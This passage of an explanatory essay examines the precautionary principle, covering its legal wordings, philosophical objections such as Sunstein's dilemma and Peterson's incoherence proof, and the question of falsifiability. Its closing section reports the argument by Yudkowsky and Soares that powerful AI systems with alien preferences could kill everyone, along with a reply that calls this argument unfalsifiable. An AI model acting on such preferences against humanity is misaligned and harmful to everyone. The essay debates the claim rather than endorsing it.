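# Precaution about uncertain technologies: the charge of fuzzy thinking, and how to decide under deep uncertainty

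## What is being argued about, and in what terms?

The precautionary principle is a rule in environmental and public-health policy that allows or requires protective measures against a serious possible harm before scientists have established that the harm is real. The English name translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, under which West German lawmakers in the 1970s banned certain air pollutants while the evidence of damage was still inconclusive. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, date its first major appearance in an international treaty to 1987, when the countries around the North Sea adopted a version as a guide to regulating pollutants. The European Union now bases its environmental policy on the principle by treaty, and France wrote it into its constitution in 2005. Critics object that the principle is too imprecise, and the dangers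 behind it too speculative, to deserve a place in serious decisions.

A long dispute over beef illustrates most of the argument. In the 1980s the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, banned growth hormones in beef production. European regulators had no conclusive proof that the meat harms people who eat it, but they held that its safety was in doubt. The United States replied that the ban lacked a scientific basis and that the hormones posed no risk to human health. Roughly, the Europeans were saying that we do not know the meat is safe, and the Americans that there is no evidence it is dangerous. Both claims can be true at once, which is one reason such disputes last so long.

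Sandin (2004), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Concept of Precaution*, uses genetically modified crops to distinguish two objections to the cautious side. A campaigner argues that we should prohibit the crops because we do not know whether they are environmentally safe. An opponent can reply that we do know they are safe, or can accept that we do not know but object that a lack of knowledge is not obviously a reason for a ban. In the beef case, the American government mostly made the first objection and argued about the evidence. The general complaint against precaution is the second objection, which better data on hormones would not settle.

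Each slogan also becomes a fallacy when stretched too far. It is an argument from ignorance to conclude that a technology is dangerous because nobody has shown that it is safe, or that it is safe because nobody has shown that it is dangerous. The Nature Institute's discussion of genetically modified crops quotes a European Environment Agency finding that people have repeatedly read "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm". The first supports the second only if someone has looked for the harm in a way that would have found it.

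### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Under Principle 15, states may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protective measures when the environment faces serious or irreversible damage.

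This rule does little more than stop people from citing scientific uncertainty as a reason not to act. A minister who refuses to act because the measure costs too much, or who gives no reason, has not broken it. Turner and Hartzell, who credit the point to the philosopher Carl Cranor among others, note that someone can comply fully while taking no precautions at all, provided that they never cite scientific uncertainty in their defence. Sandin calls such versions of the precautionary principle "argumentative" because they govern which arguments count in a debate without settling what anyone should do.

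The other standard wording came from a January 1998 meeting at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters in the United States. The organiser's report, the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), lists 32 participants, including treaty negotiators, activists, scholars and scientists. They agreed that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully settled the causes and effects, and that whoever proposes the activity, not the public, "should bear the burden of proof". They objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt, and that victims have to prove what caused the damage.

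The Wingspread statement addresses the burden of proof in a separate sentence, which people who quote the statement often leave out. The omission matters because, as Turner and Hartzell observe, a demand for precautionary measures does not logically imply that the burden shifts. A government could take precautions at public expense and still leave it to the public to prove the danger.

In the beef case, a rule like Rio's would have stopped a European minister from saying "we will wait for proof", but it would not have required a ban. The full Wingspread statement would have required the minister to do something, and the companies that wanted to sell the hormones to show that the meat was safe.

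### Three parts of any precautionary principle

The two texts are the best known of many versions of the principle. To compare these versions, philosophers have broken the principle into parts. Sandin proposed in 1999 that most versions fit one conditional sentence: if there is a threat, and the threat is uncertain, then some action is mandatory. Neil Manson arrived at a similar scheme in 2002, which Turner and Hartzell adopt. On Manson's account, every version has a damage condition (which harm triggers it), a knowledge condition (how much evidence of the causal link is needed) and a remedy (which measure follows, from funding research on alternatives to an outright ban).

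The remaining element of Sandin's scheme is the command, meaning how binding the measure is. The same measure can be optional under one text and required under another. For instance, European food law permits precautionary measures, while the Wingspread statement requires them.

| Version | Harm that triggers it | Evidence needed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, short of full scientific certainty | Uncertainty may not excuse a delay of cost-effective measures |
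| EU food safety regulation of 2002, Article 7 | Harmful effects on health | An assessment that finds harm possible but leaves it uncertain | Authorities may adopt provisional measures until they have a fuller assessment |
| Wingspread statement | Any harm to human health or the environment | A threat, with causes and effects not fully settled | Someone should take precautionary measures; the proponent must prove safety |

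A change in any column produces a different principle. Two people who both support "the precautionary principle" may therefore disagree about every practical case, and a refutation of one version may not apply to another. The middle column causes the most trouble, because the evidence for "a threat" can be anything from a replicated animal study to a story that nobody can rule out. Manson gave the name "catastrophe principle" to the most extreme version, in which the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to trigger the remedy.

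### Risk, uncertainty, ignorance and deep uncertainty

The evidence in that middle column differs in kind as well as amount. In everyday speech and most of the legal texts, "uncertainty" covers all the kinds, but decision theorists use three terms. The definitions below follow the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The examples come from *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 study in which the EU's European Environment Agency reviewed a century of hazards.

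In a situation of risk, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Asbestos has been an example since about 1965. By then, researchers knew that the dust caused respiratory disease, lung cancer and mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs), and they could say how often.

Under uncertainty, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes, but their probabilities are missing or imprecise. From 1969, for example, experts could identify the danger that feeding antibiotics to farm animals would spread resistance to those drugs to people, but they could not say how likely this was.

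Under ignorance, even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Before 1974, nobody assessing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans) could have assigned even a low probability to the destruction of the ozone layer, because nobody had thought of it as a possible outcome.

The same substance can fall into different ones of these classes, depending on the date and which possible harm is under discussion. For example, the agency puts asbestos under ignorance for mesothelioma before 1959, although it dates the first credible warning about asbestos dust to 1898.

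The fourth term, deep uncertainty, comes from policy planning. It describes a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that links actions to consequences, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, from RAND, the American research institute that developed much of the method, defines it by the model and the probabilities alone. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) uses sustainable development as its example. One planner expects technology to advance faster than resources are depleted, and another expects the opposite. They use different models of the economy, and they may also disagree about how much economic growth would justify losing a forest.

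Deep uncertainty, unlike plain uncertainty, can arise among people who are each quite sure of themselves. Every expert may hold a precise probability, but if the probabilities differ and nobody can show whose model is right, the group has no single probability to base its decision on.

Evidence can also be too strong for the word "precaution" to fit. In Sandin's example, a parachute is a precaution for an aerobatics pilot, who expects not to need it, but not for someone who plans to jump from 13,000 feet and would almost certainly die without it. The same limit applies in public policy. In *More or less precaution?*, a 2013 European Environment Agency chapter, David Gee writes that governments missed their chance to take precautions against smoking in the 1950s and 1960s, and by the 1990s could only prevent a harm that everyone knew about. Of 34 case histories, he counts five as real precautions,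 including the beef hormone ban.

### Three charges against precaution

"Fuzzy-thinking objection" is an umbrella label for the claim that precautionary reasoning is too imprecise or untestable to take seriously. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records complaints that precautionary principles are too vague to guide action, paralyse decisions, are anti-scientific and promote a culture of irrational fear. These complaints are grouped here into three charges for clarity, though no particular critic has set them out in this form.

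One charge is that the precautionary principle gives no usable guidance because it is either too vague or too strict. Two regulators can read a vague version and reach opposite decisions, while a precise version tends to forbid too much. Sandin gives the example of the rule "if an action might lead to damage, avoid it". Wearing a bow tie to a party might, through some very long causal chain, bring about the end of the world, so the rule forbids it. But leaving the bow tie at home might have the same result, so the rule forbids that too. Swedish fishermen made a similar complaint in the 1990s, when they told their government that applying the principle to fisheries would mean no fishing at all. Turner and Hartzell suspect that the two problems are connected, because making the principle more precise always makes it less plausible.

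Critics also charge that some warnings, as distinct from the precautionary principle itself, are unfalsifiable. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count decisively against it. "This hormone will raise cancer rates among consumers by a tenth within five years" is falsifiable. "This hormone might do serious harm in the long run" looks much less so, since it is compatible with five harmless years, or even twenty. Critics conclude that such a warning has no more standing than a superstition. The charge is hard to assess because some real harms do appear only after many years. Gee's chapter cites diethylstilboestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, some of whose damage appeared only in the next generation.

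The remaining charge is that the warnings are a tactic. The computer industry calls this FUD, short for fear, uncertainty and doubt, which means spreading alarm to influence people without giving them evidence. The policy writers Henry Miller and Gregory Conko made the accusation directly in 2000. Sandin reports that they called the precautionary principle "a neologism coined by opponents of technology" who want grounds for banning what they dislike, and that they suspected regulators of using caution as a pretext for more regulation.

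All three could come up in the beef dispute. An American exporter might ask how large a residue counts as a threat, or which experiment would persuade the Europeans to lift the ban, and get no clear answer to either question. He might also suspect that the ban exists to protect European farmers from competition. That suspicion fits how some observers of the transatlantic conflict have portrayed Europe, as protectionist.

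The charges need separate answers because they are logically independent. A protectionist can issue a true warning, and a sincere campaigner can issue one that nobody could test. A legislature might clarify a vague statute and still receive warnings from protectionists and warnings that can't be tested.

### What hangs on the answer

If the objection succeeded outright, decision-makers would ignore any danger that nobody can yet state precisely and test. They would then not consider some dangers until the damage was done. In a 2001 newspaper article from which Turner and Hartzell quote, the journalist Michael Pollan wrote that analysts leave whatever they cannot quantify out of their equations, and that the technology goes ahead in the absence of proven harm. This can happen without anyone deciding that the danger is small.

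Ordinary politics also discourages early action. The European Environment Agency points out that the costs of preventive action are usually tangible, short-term and easy to allocate, while the costs of failing to act are diffuse and come later. Its case histories include radiation injuries, which doctors and researchers were reporting as early as 1896, and the 1974 warning about CFCs. Johnson & Johnson removed CFCs from its aerosols in 1977, eight years before scientists discovered the ozone hole, so it was possible to act before the warning was confirmed. However, the agency chose hazards that everyone now recognises, so its cases can show the harm that delay can cause but not how often early warnings turn out to be right.

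If decision-makers instead ignore the objection altogether, any fear that someone can imagine is enough to stop any technology, since there is always some chain of events that ends in disaster. The same reasoning would also stop the precaution. Manson objected to the catastrophe principle on these grounds, arguing that the protective measure might itself, for all anyone knows, lead to catastrophe in the long run. He compared the principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible punishment for unbelief is infinite. That argument fails to guide anyone once they imagine a god who punishes people for believing out of fear. The European Environment Agency, which favours precaution, concedes that too much of it also deprives society of innovations and whole lines of scientific inquiry.

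Most serious positions lie between these extremes and differ over how much evidence should be enough to act on. The agency describes a scale of "levels of proof" that runs from the European Commission's test of reasonable grounds for concern to the criminal court's proof beyond reasonable doubt. It notes that military intelligence services, which have long worked with high stakes and poor evidence, do not wait for proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the agency's view, the right level for a given technology depends on the size and nature of the possible harm, the claimed benefits, the alternatives, and the consequences of being wrong in either direction. It calls the choice a political decision because the level changes who suffers from the mistakes.

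## Is the precautionary principle too vague or too strict to guide a decision?

The best-known argument that the precautionary principle gives no usable guidance is a dilemma, which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pressed hardest. Critics argue that weak versions of the principle are truisms and that strong versions forbid every option, including the precaution itself. As Boyer-Kassem (2017) explains in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, they consider the weak versions trivial because nobody claims that precaution requires certainty. They say the strong versions would rule out protective regulations because these can themselves do harm.

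### Sunstein's dilemma

Step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every version of the principle is either weak, meaning that it only stops people from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, or strong, meaning that it requires regulation wherever there is a possible risk.
2. Everyone already accepts the weak version, and it does not select any particular measure.
3. Every option, including regulation, carries some possible risk to health, safety or the environment.
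4. The strong version therefore forbids every option.

Sunstein's "strong" version of the principle requires regulators to act on any possible risk "even if the supporting evidence remains speculative" and the economic costs are high, according to his definition as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *Precautions & nature*, an essay that makes the same argument, accepts that pleas for caution seem quite sensible in ordinary life and objects to the principle's strongest forms.

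Insecticides in countries with malaria show how the strong version fails. The chemicals make farm workers ill and damage the environment, so the strong version requires a ban. But without them crops may fail and malaria may spread, so it also forbids the ban. A substitute that is less toxic to the nervous system may turn out to cause cancer, and even a harmless one could cost so much that the country has less to spend on other threats to health. The strong version rules out any option that could kill someone, so it rules out all of these options.

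The second step is less convincing than it looks, because some people have denied the weak version. In 1993 the tobacco company Philip Morris set up and funded a supposedly independent body, The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which argued that nobody should act against a potential danger until there was full scientific proof of it. The weak version rules out this argument. It also has more force when combined with other law. European institutions have a separate duty to protect public health, which they must carry out once they can no longer use uncertainty as a reason not to act. In 2018 the General Court of the European Union upheld restrictions on several pesticides, and the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson says parts of those restrictions would have had no legal basis without the precautionary principle.

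The economist Alan Randall objects to the third and fourth steps of Sunstein's argument, which he says rest on two unstated assumptions. One is that any risk triggers the principle, although most official versions mention serious harm. The other is that the dangers of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. They usually were not in the European Environment Agency's case histories. Removing CFCs from spray cans, for example, did not expose anyone to a danger comparable to the loss of the ozone layer.

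But Randall's reply does not help much in the insecticide case, since the possible harms are serious on both sides. Hansson accepts that the principle is of little use when people must choose between two risks of the same high priority, and he thinks they then need another rule for weighing them. He gives this as a main reason why the principle has no prominent role in clinical medicine, where a cancer treatment can cause a second cancer. Ahteensuu (2007) separates the claim that the principle is flawed in itself from the more limited claim that it should not govern a particular decision. The insecticide case supports only the more limited claim.

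### Can the principle be made precise?

*Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002), written by five researchers in Stockholm including Hansson, was the fullest early defence of the principle. It answered critics such as Gail Charnley, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, who had compared the conflict between risk analysis and precaution to the one between evolution and creationism. The paper collected five accusations from the literature: that the principle is ill-defined, is absolutist, increases risk-taking, is a value judgement and is unscientific.

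Sandin and colleagues conceded much of the charge of vagueness. Other decision rules are vague too, and "Only perform those risk reductions that are scientifically justified" needs as much interpretation as anything in the Rio Declaration. But they called this a weak defence, because the faults of other rules are no reason to adopt the precautionary principle. Court cases and official guidance also partly make up for the loose wording of older rules, and in 2002 the precautionary principle had little of either. They concluded that its supporters could and should remedy the vagueness by specifying the four parts of Sandin's scheme: the harm, the evidence, the measure and the command.

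The accusation of absolutism is aimed at what Sunstein calls the strong version of the principle, which seems to make people attend to absurdly unlikely dangers. Sandin and colleagues replied that they could find no authoritative version that demands action without any evidence of a hazard. They also suggested combining the principle with a *de minimis* rule, which sets a probability below which a regulator may ignore a risk. American food regulators had already adopted this idea. The Delaney Amendment banned every food additive that causes cancer, however slightly it raises the risk, and in the early 1980s the Food and Drug Administration began using *de minimis* risk as grounds for not enforcing the ban to the letter. A regulator who applies the rule only has to know whether the probability is below the limit, which is much easier than estimating the probability itself.

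They answered the claim that precaution increases risk-taking by arguing that the problem is framing the decision too narrowly. An analyst who looks only at crop protection will get the wrong answer about insecticides under any rule, including cost-benefit analysis. They admitted that the precautionary principle, used as a slogan, may tempt people to focus on one conspicuous threat, and they proposed applying the principle to the precautionary measures as well. This is good advice, but in the malaria case it brings back the conflict Sunstein described.

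The European Commission had meanwhile published its own account of the principle, in February 2000. It fills in the four parts as follows.

| Question | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Which hazards? | Possible dangers to the environment or to human, animal or plant health that are inconsistent with the EU's chosen level of protection |
| How much evidence? | A preliminary, objective scientific evaluation that gives reasonable grounds for concern |
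| Which measures? | Those that meet six conditions |
| How binding? | The authorities judge whether action is necessary; the General Court held in 2018 that they must take appropriate measures |

Under the six conditions, a measure must be proportional to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory, and consistent with similar measures already taken. The authorities must examine the potential benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, and review the measure when new scientific data arrive. They must also be able to assign someone responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

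Under these conditions, a minister considering a ban on insecticides would have to count the malaria deaths it might cause. Sunstein's refutation therefore does not apply to the Commission's version. That version is not a truism either, since a government would violate it by ignoring reasonable grounds for concern or by keeping a ban after the reasons for it had gone. Hansson thinks the EU violates the review condition in its laws on genetically modified organisms, which are still based on the scientific uncertainties of the 1970s.

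Two honest regulators could still disagree about what "proportional" or "reasonable" means. Sandin and colleagues point out that legislators routinely leave courts to interpret such phrases, and that "full scientific proof" is no easier to interpret. This seems right, and it answers the charge that the principle is uniquely vague. But the Commission achieved its precision partly by adding an examination of costs and benefits, so a critic can fairly ask what the precautionary principle itself adds.

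### Hansson's model and the baby cream

Hansson answers that the principle determines which evidence may inform a decision. In his model, scientists collect data and add a claim to the body of accepted knowledge, which he calls the scientific corpus, only when the support for it is strong. The standard is strict because later research builds on the corpus, so a false claim can lead that research into a dead end. Most policy draws on the corpus, but the precautionary principle also lets policy draw directly on the data when a suspected danger has some scientific support but has not yet been accepted as fact.

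He illustrates this with an invented case. Researchers mix a product containing nanoparticles into pig feed to help the pigs absorb nutrients, and some of the pigs develop liver cancer. The particles entered the pigs' blood through the small intestine. Some moisturising baby creams contain the same particles. Toxicologists find no sign that the particles can pass through healthy skin, but nobody has any data on skin damaged by infection or disease. The toxicologists report that they do not know whether the cream is dangerous, and a safety agency has to decide what to do about it.

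An agency that relied on the corpus alone would leave the cream on sale, because "these particles cause cancer in humans" is not an established fact. Hansson thinks the agency has a reasonable case for removing the particles, at least until it knows more. The case fits the Commission's conditions well, because parents can do without one ingredient in a moisturiser and a study of damaged skin would show whether to lift the ban. If the particles were part of a drug that kept infants alive, the same evidence might well not be enough to justify removing them.

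Three rules keep the direct route scientific. Policy-makers should consider the same type of evidence as scientists and judge its strength in the same way. They may differ only in how much evidence they require. They therefore cannot use this route to act on a fear that has no data behind it.

The model can also be used to answer the last two of the five charges. Sandin and colleagues distinguish a rule that contradicts science, as creationism does, from one that is just not derived from it. No decision rule is derived from science alone, including the rule that one should act only on scientific proof. Deciding how much evidence to require is a value judgement, even when the requirement is proof. Scientists choose their standard of proof largely to make research efficient, so it would be "a strange coincidence" if the same standard were always right for protecting people.

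Outside health and the environment, hardly anyone disputes acting against a possible danger before it is certain. An engineer closes a lift on fairly weak signs of a damaged cable, and people expect a central bank to act against a possible financial crisis before it is sure that one is coming. Hansson suspects that environmental policy needs a named principle only because people with interests or ideologies at stake keep disputing precaution there, though they accept it in other areas.

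### Steel's answer to the paralysis argument

In a 2015 book, the philosopher Daniel Steel tried to answer Sunstein's argument by revising the principle. He starts from a rule much like Rio's and adds a requirement of proportionality, which has two parts. *Consistency* requires that the version of the principle that recommends a measure not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* requires decision-makers to choose the least costly of the measures that pass this test.

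The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a procedure for applying the precautionary principle. Decision-makers first choose a safety target and count any failure to meet it as the harm. They then look for the lowest standard of evidence at which the principle can be applied consistently. If "someone can imagine it" produces contradictions, they try a more demanding standard, such as "there is a known mechanism and some supporting data". They must not raise the standard so far that uncertainty again becomes a reason to delay precautions endlessly.

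Suppose farmers in one country use an insecticide only on cut flowers. The safety target is fewer than a thousand extra deaths a year, and animal studies suggest the chemical might cause more than that through cancer. If the mere possibility of harm is enough to reject a policy, a ban fails, because someone can imagine it ruining flower growers and setting off a civil war. If the standard is a known mechanism with supporting data, only the cancer risk meets it, so the ban is consistent with the principle. If a cheaper measure, such as protective clothing, would also meet the safety target, it is more efficient than a ban.

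In another country, health workers use the same chemical against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. There is much stronger evidence that malaria kills when mosquito control lapses than that the chemical causes cancer. Any standard of evidence low enough to include the cancer risk will also include the malaria risk, so a complete ban fails the consistency test wherever the standard is set. The government has to look for a partial restriction, such as allowing spraying only inside houses, and check that it keeps deaths from both causes below the target.

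Steel's test improves on Sunstein's strong version because it gives different answers in the two countries, and for a sensible reason. It also selects a measure, so it avoids the vagueness of the weak version.

The principle does not escape paralysis in every case. If there is no intermediate option, and both spraying and not spraying would cause more than a thousand deaths on equally good evidence, the consistency test rules out both. The government could then raise the target to ten thousand deaths, so that perhaps only malaria deaths would exceed it. But it would then have decided which deaths matter more without using the consistency test. Steel therefore answers the claim that precaution always paralyses, but decision-makers still need a way to compare losses when every option will probably kill many people.

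### Peterson's incoherence argument

Martin Peterson, who had helped write the 2002 defence, came to think that the principle could not be repaired. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson, 2006), he offered two proofs that no version of it can satisfy a set of reasonable requirements on rational decisions. He restated the argument for general readers in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (2007). He complained there that advocates seldom commit to one precise version, so he tested a minimal condition that he thought every advocate must accept. The stronger of the two proofs combines four conditions.

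- *Precaution.* If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, choose the other. The condition applies only when the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- *Dominance.* If an option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, and better in some circumstances, it is preferable.
- *Total order.* A person can compare any two options, and the comparisons form a consistent ranking.
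- *Archimedes.* Making a good outcome less likely and a mediocre one more likely makes an option worse, but some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.

"Fatal" here means only that the outcome falls below some cut-off, which may be blurred. The conflict is mainly between precaution and the Archimedean condition. Boyer-Kassem illustrates the trade-off with figures like these, which he adapts from Steel. Suppose the loss of 10 is the fatal outcome.

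| | Gain of 10 | Gain of 5 | Loss of 5 | Loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Option B | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

Option B gives up some chance of the best outcome in exchange for a smaller chance of the fatal one. Both options have an average value of zero, so a person who judges them by average value regards them as equally good. But option A is ten percentage points more likely to be fatal. If that difference is large enough, precaution requires her to prefer option B, which contradicts her view that the two are equally good. Peterson's proof requires only rankings such as "more likely" and "less likely", not exact numbers. Since he regards the other three conditions as fundamental to rationality, he gives up precaution.

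Boyer-Kassem accepted the proof's logic but disputed its premises. He objected that the proof requires a complete list of possible outcomes, while many writers consider the principle most important when the list is incomplete, as it was for CFCs before 1974. He also objected that the Archimedean condition begs the question. People who accept precaution, as Peterson himself describes them, hold that some outcomes are so bad that no benefit makes up for the risk, and the Archimedean condition denies this.

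Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson misstated precaution, because Peterson's formal version considers only the single most likely way in which each option could be fatal. His counterexample is a leaking nuclear plant where a repair team can take one of two actions but does not know exactly what is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one action kills the team under a single condition, which has a probability of 20 per cent, and the other kills it under any of five conditions, each with a probability of about 10 per cent. Peterson's version recommends the second action because 10 per cent is lower than 20, but that action kills the team about half the time, so no cautious person would choose it.

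In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) maintained that he could answer every objection. In his response, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), Boyer-Kassem largely withdrew the objection about incomplete lists, agreeing that it makes sense to suppose that people could rank likelihoods if they knew more. He also reported that Peterson now agreed that the intuition behind the Archimedean condition conflicts with the precautionary principle. They still disagreed about the reactor. Peterson replied that some ways of describing the states of the world are better than others, and Boyer-Kassem objected that Peterson had given no general reason why.

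Defenders could reply that lives and money cannot be compared on one scale, so people cannot rank all options as Peterson assumes. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) makes this reply harder to sustain by proving similar results without assuming that people can compare all options or all likelihoods, and without the dominance condition. Suppose two options have the same possible outcomes, only one of which is catastrophic, and one option is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. It is enough for Stewart's results that the more dangerous option is acceptable in one such pair. To keep precaution in Peterson's form, a person would have to reject the more dangerous option in every such pair, whatever its other advantages.

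Most people do not decide this way about their own lives. A patient may accept a spinal operation that is more likely to kill him than physiotherapy is, because it gives him a better chance of walking again. A defender could reply that regulators may not gamble with other people's lives as patients gamble with their own, a moral position that the theorem does not refute. The exchange showed that precaution in this strict form is incompatible with ordinary trade-offs between danger and benefit, but not that the principle contradicts itself. The Commission's version, which requires an examination of benefits and costs, does not obviously imply Peterson's condition. Stewart suggests applying trade-offs and precaution one after the other instead of both at once. A related proposal is to interpret the principle as maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

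### Which suspicions are plausible enough?

Both the Commission's text and Hansson's model depend on distinguishing reasonable suspicions from ones that anyone could invent. Hansson illustrates the difference with two suspected dangers of nanotechnology. One is that inhaled nanoparticles cause disease, and the other is "grey goo", a swarm of microscopic robots that replicates out of control. Neither danger has been established, but only the suspicion about inhaled particles is strong enough to trigger the precautionary principle.

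Asbestos particles are known to be harmful, so it is reasonable to ask whether nanoparticles do similar damage. People regularly breathe in nanoparticles without apparent harm, and nobody can yet call the danger probable, but the suspicion is specific and researchers can investigate it. Grey goo, by contrast, requires robots that copy themselves in a way that may not be possible. It might be true that if someone builds such robots, they will run out of control, but that does not give a regulator grounds to act while there are serious doubts that anyone could build them.

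Hansson requires, at minimum, that a suspected danger be more plausible than rival suppositions that would lead people to do the opposite. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism fails this test. It comes from a fraudulent paper that has since been retracted, and good epidemiological studies have found no connection. Campaigners answer that scientists cannot exclude a connection with absolute certainty, but scientists cannot exclude one for skipping ropes or strawberries either, and it is no less plausible that the vaccine protects against autism. The same reasoning applies to most claims of danger that rest on mere possibility, such as the one about Sandin's bow tie.

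Plausibility in this sense differs from probability. The philosopher David Resnik, who also limits precaution to plausible threats, judges a hypothesis by such things as its coherence with other knowledge, its explanatory power and its analogy with known cases. He accepts that a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost certain not to happen. Under a *de minimis* rule, we might then dismiss a threat that passes Resnik's test, and what to do about very small probabilities of enormous harm remains an open question.

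Hansson divides the decision between scientists, who judge how strong the evidence is, and policy-makers, who judge how much of it they need for a given decision. Courts may review the result. Sweden's 1985 chemicals law, for instance, required a "reasonable scientific foundation" for precautionary measures, and somebody had to apply that phrase to each substance. The division is useful, but the roles overlap somewhat. Experts who say that self-replicating robots are too remote a prospect to discuss are judging relevance as well as evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid such judgements, because how sure they need to be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be.

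### Does precaution distort belief?

Some defenders apply precaution to the assessment of evidence, proposing to give more weight to evidence that an activity causes serious harm than to evidence that it is safe or beneficial. The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm objected in 2002 that systematically discounting evidence on one side produces a distorted picture of the world, which would hold back science and might do more harm than good in the long run.

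The usual reply is that regulators and researchers have different aims. Researchers try above all to avoid false positives, which means accepting effects that do not exist, because later work depends on their results. For a regulator, a false negative can be much worse. An agency that mistakes a harmless substance for a toxic one deprives people of a product, but people may die if it makes the opposite mistake. The philosopher Stephen John therefore argues that the two activities call for different standards.

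This reply works better for some proposals than for others. If the toxicologists in the baby-cream case double-count every study that found tumours, they will give the agency an exaggerated estimate of the danger, and the agency will be unable to tell how exaggerated it is. This is what Harris and Holm feared. If the toxicologists instead report the evidence as it stands, and the agency acts on a one-in-five suspicion without waiting for near certainty, nobody has a distorted belief. Hansson's rule that policy-makers must judge the strength of the evidence exactly as scientists do allows only this second kind of precaution.

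Peterson's own proposal is more open to objection. He rejects the principle as a guide to action but keeps it as a guide to belief, holding that it is rational to consider a new substance dangerous until sound science shows that it is safe. In a 2006 London drug trial, six healthy volunteers became critically ill after receiving a new antibody at almost the same time. Peterson thinks that if the researchers had believed the drug was dangerous, they would have given the doses one by one. But they could have done the same while admitting that they did not know whether it was dangerous. Peterson rejects the further step of reversing the burden of proof, because many people already believe that genetically modified food is safe and he doubts that they should change their minds without being given a reason.

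Toxicologists have long had a practical method that avoids the problem. To set an acceptable dose for humans, they take the dose that proved acceptable in animal experiments and usually divide it by 100. This factor is a safety margin for what they don't know, not a claim that people are a hundred times as sensitive as rats. They can replace the factor when they have better information.

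## Does it count against a warning that it cannot yet be tested?

Critics of precaution often demand that a warning be falsifiable as well as plausible. The demand goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994), who proposed falsifiability as the mark of a scientific theory. He relied on a logical asymmetry. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. Conversely, one sighting proves the claim that a non-white swan exists, but nobody can refute it without checking every swan.

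Assurances are often like the claim about all swans ("this additive never harms anyone"), and warnings are often like the claim about the exception ("this additive harms someone at some dose"). A critic who applies Popper's test mechanically will call the assurance scientific and the warning unscientific, whatever the evidence for either.

Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, argues that falsifiability is the wrong test. The flat-earth theories of the nineteenth century pass it, because they implied that the southern oceans were far wider than sailors found them to be. Atomism failed it for most of its history, because its defenders held that atoms were too small for anyone to detect. Norton instead judges a claim by how strongly the evidence supports it, which is a matter of degree. He allows that unfalsifiability can be a symptom of something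 else, such as a lack of evidence or an attempt to dodge refutation. The fact that a warning cannot yet be tested therefore seems a reason to examine it more closely, but not enough to dismiss it.

### Three situations that "untestable" covers

Some warnings are too vague for any observation to refute, such as the warning that a hormone "might do serious harm in the long run". The person giving the warning can often fix this easily by saying how much harm, to whom and by when. If they refuse, the critic's complaint is justified.

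Other warnings are definite, but nobody yet has the means to check them. In Hansson's baby-cream case, the toxicologists lack data on damaged skin but could run a study to get them. For the hormone DES, some of the evidence could appear only in the next generation. In such cases, the lack of a refutation counts neither for nor against the warning, and the sensible response is to do the research.

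In the hardest cases, the only decisive test of a warning is to go ahead and see whether the disaster happens. A warning that a certain machine will kill everyone is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because building the machine and surviving would refute it. The objection to this test is that if the warning were true, nobody would be left to learn from the result. But a warning of this kind usually rests on a theory about how the technology works, and people can often test parts of that theory at little risk. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether the people who issue the warnings have offered any claims that can be tested this way.

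### The charge against predictions of AI catastrophe

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained with anything like present methods will end up with preferences that are hard to predict and very unlike ours. They argue that once such systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on behalf of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics had said that its work would destroy the world.

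They ask for a theory backed by evidence, though they agree it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of a murderous superintelligence (a machine far more capable than people in general). They call a theory about how AI training works "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has consequences only for future superintelligent systems and none that anyone can check in earlier ones.

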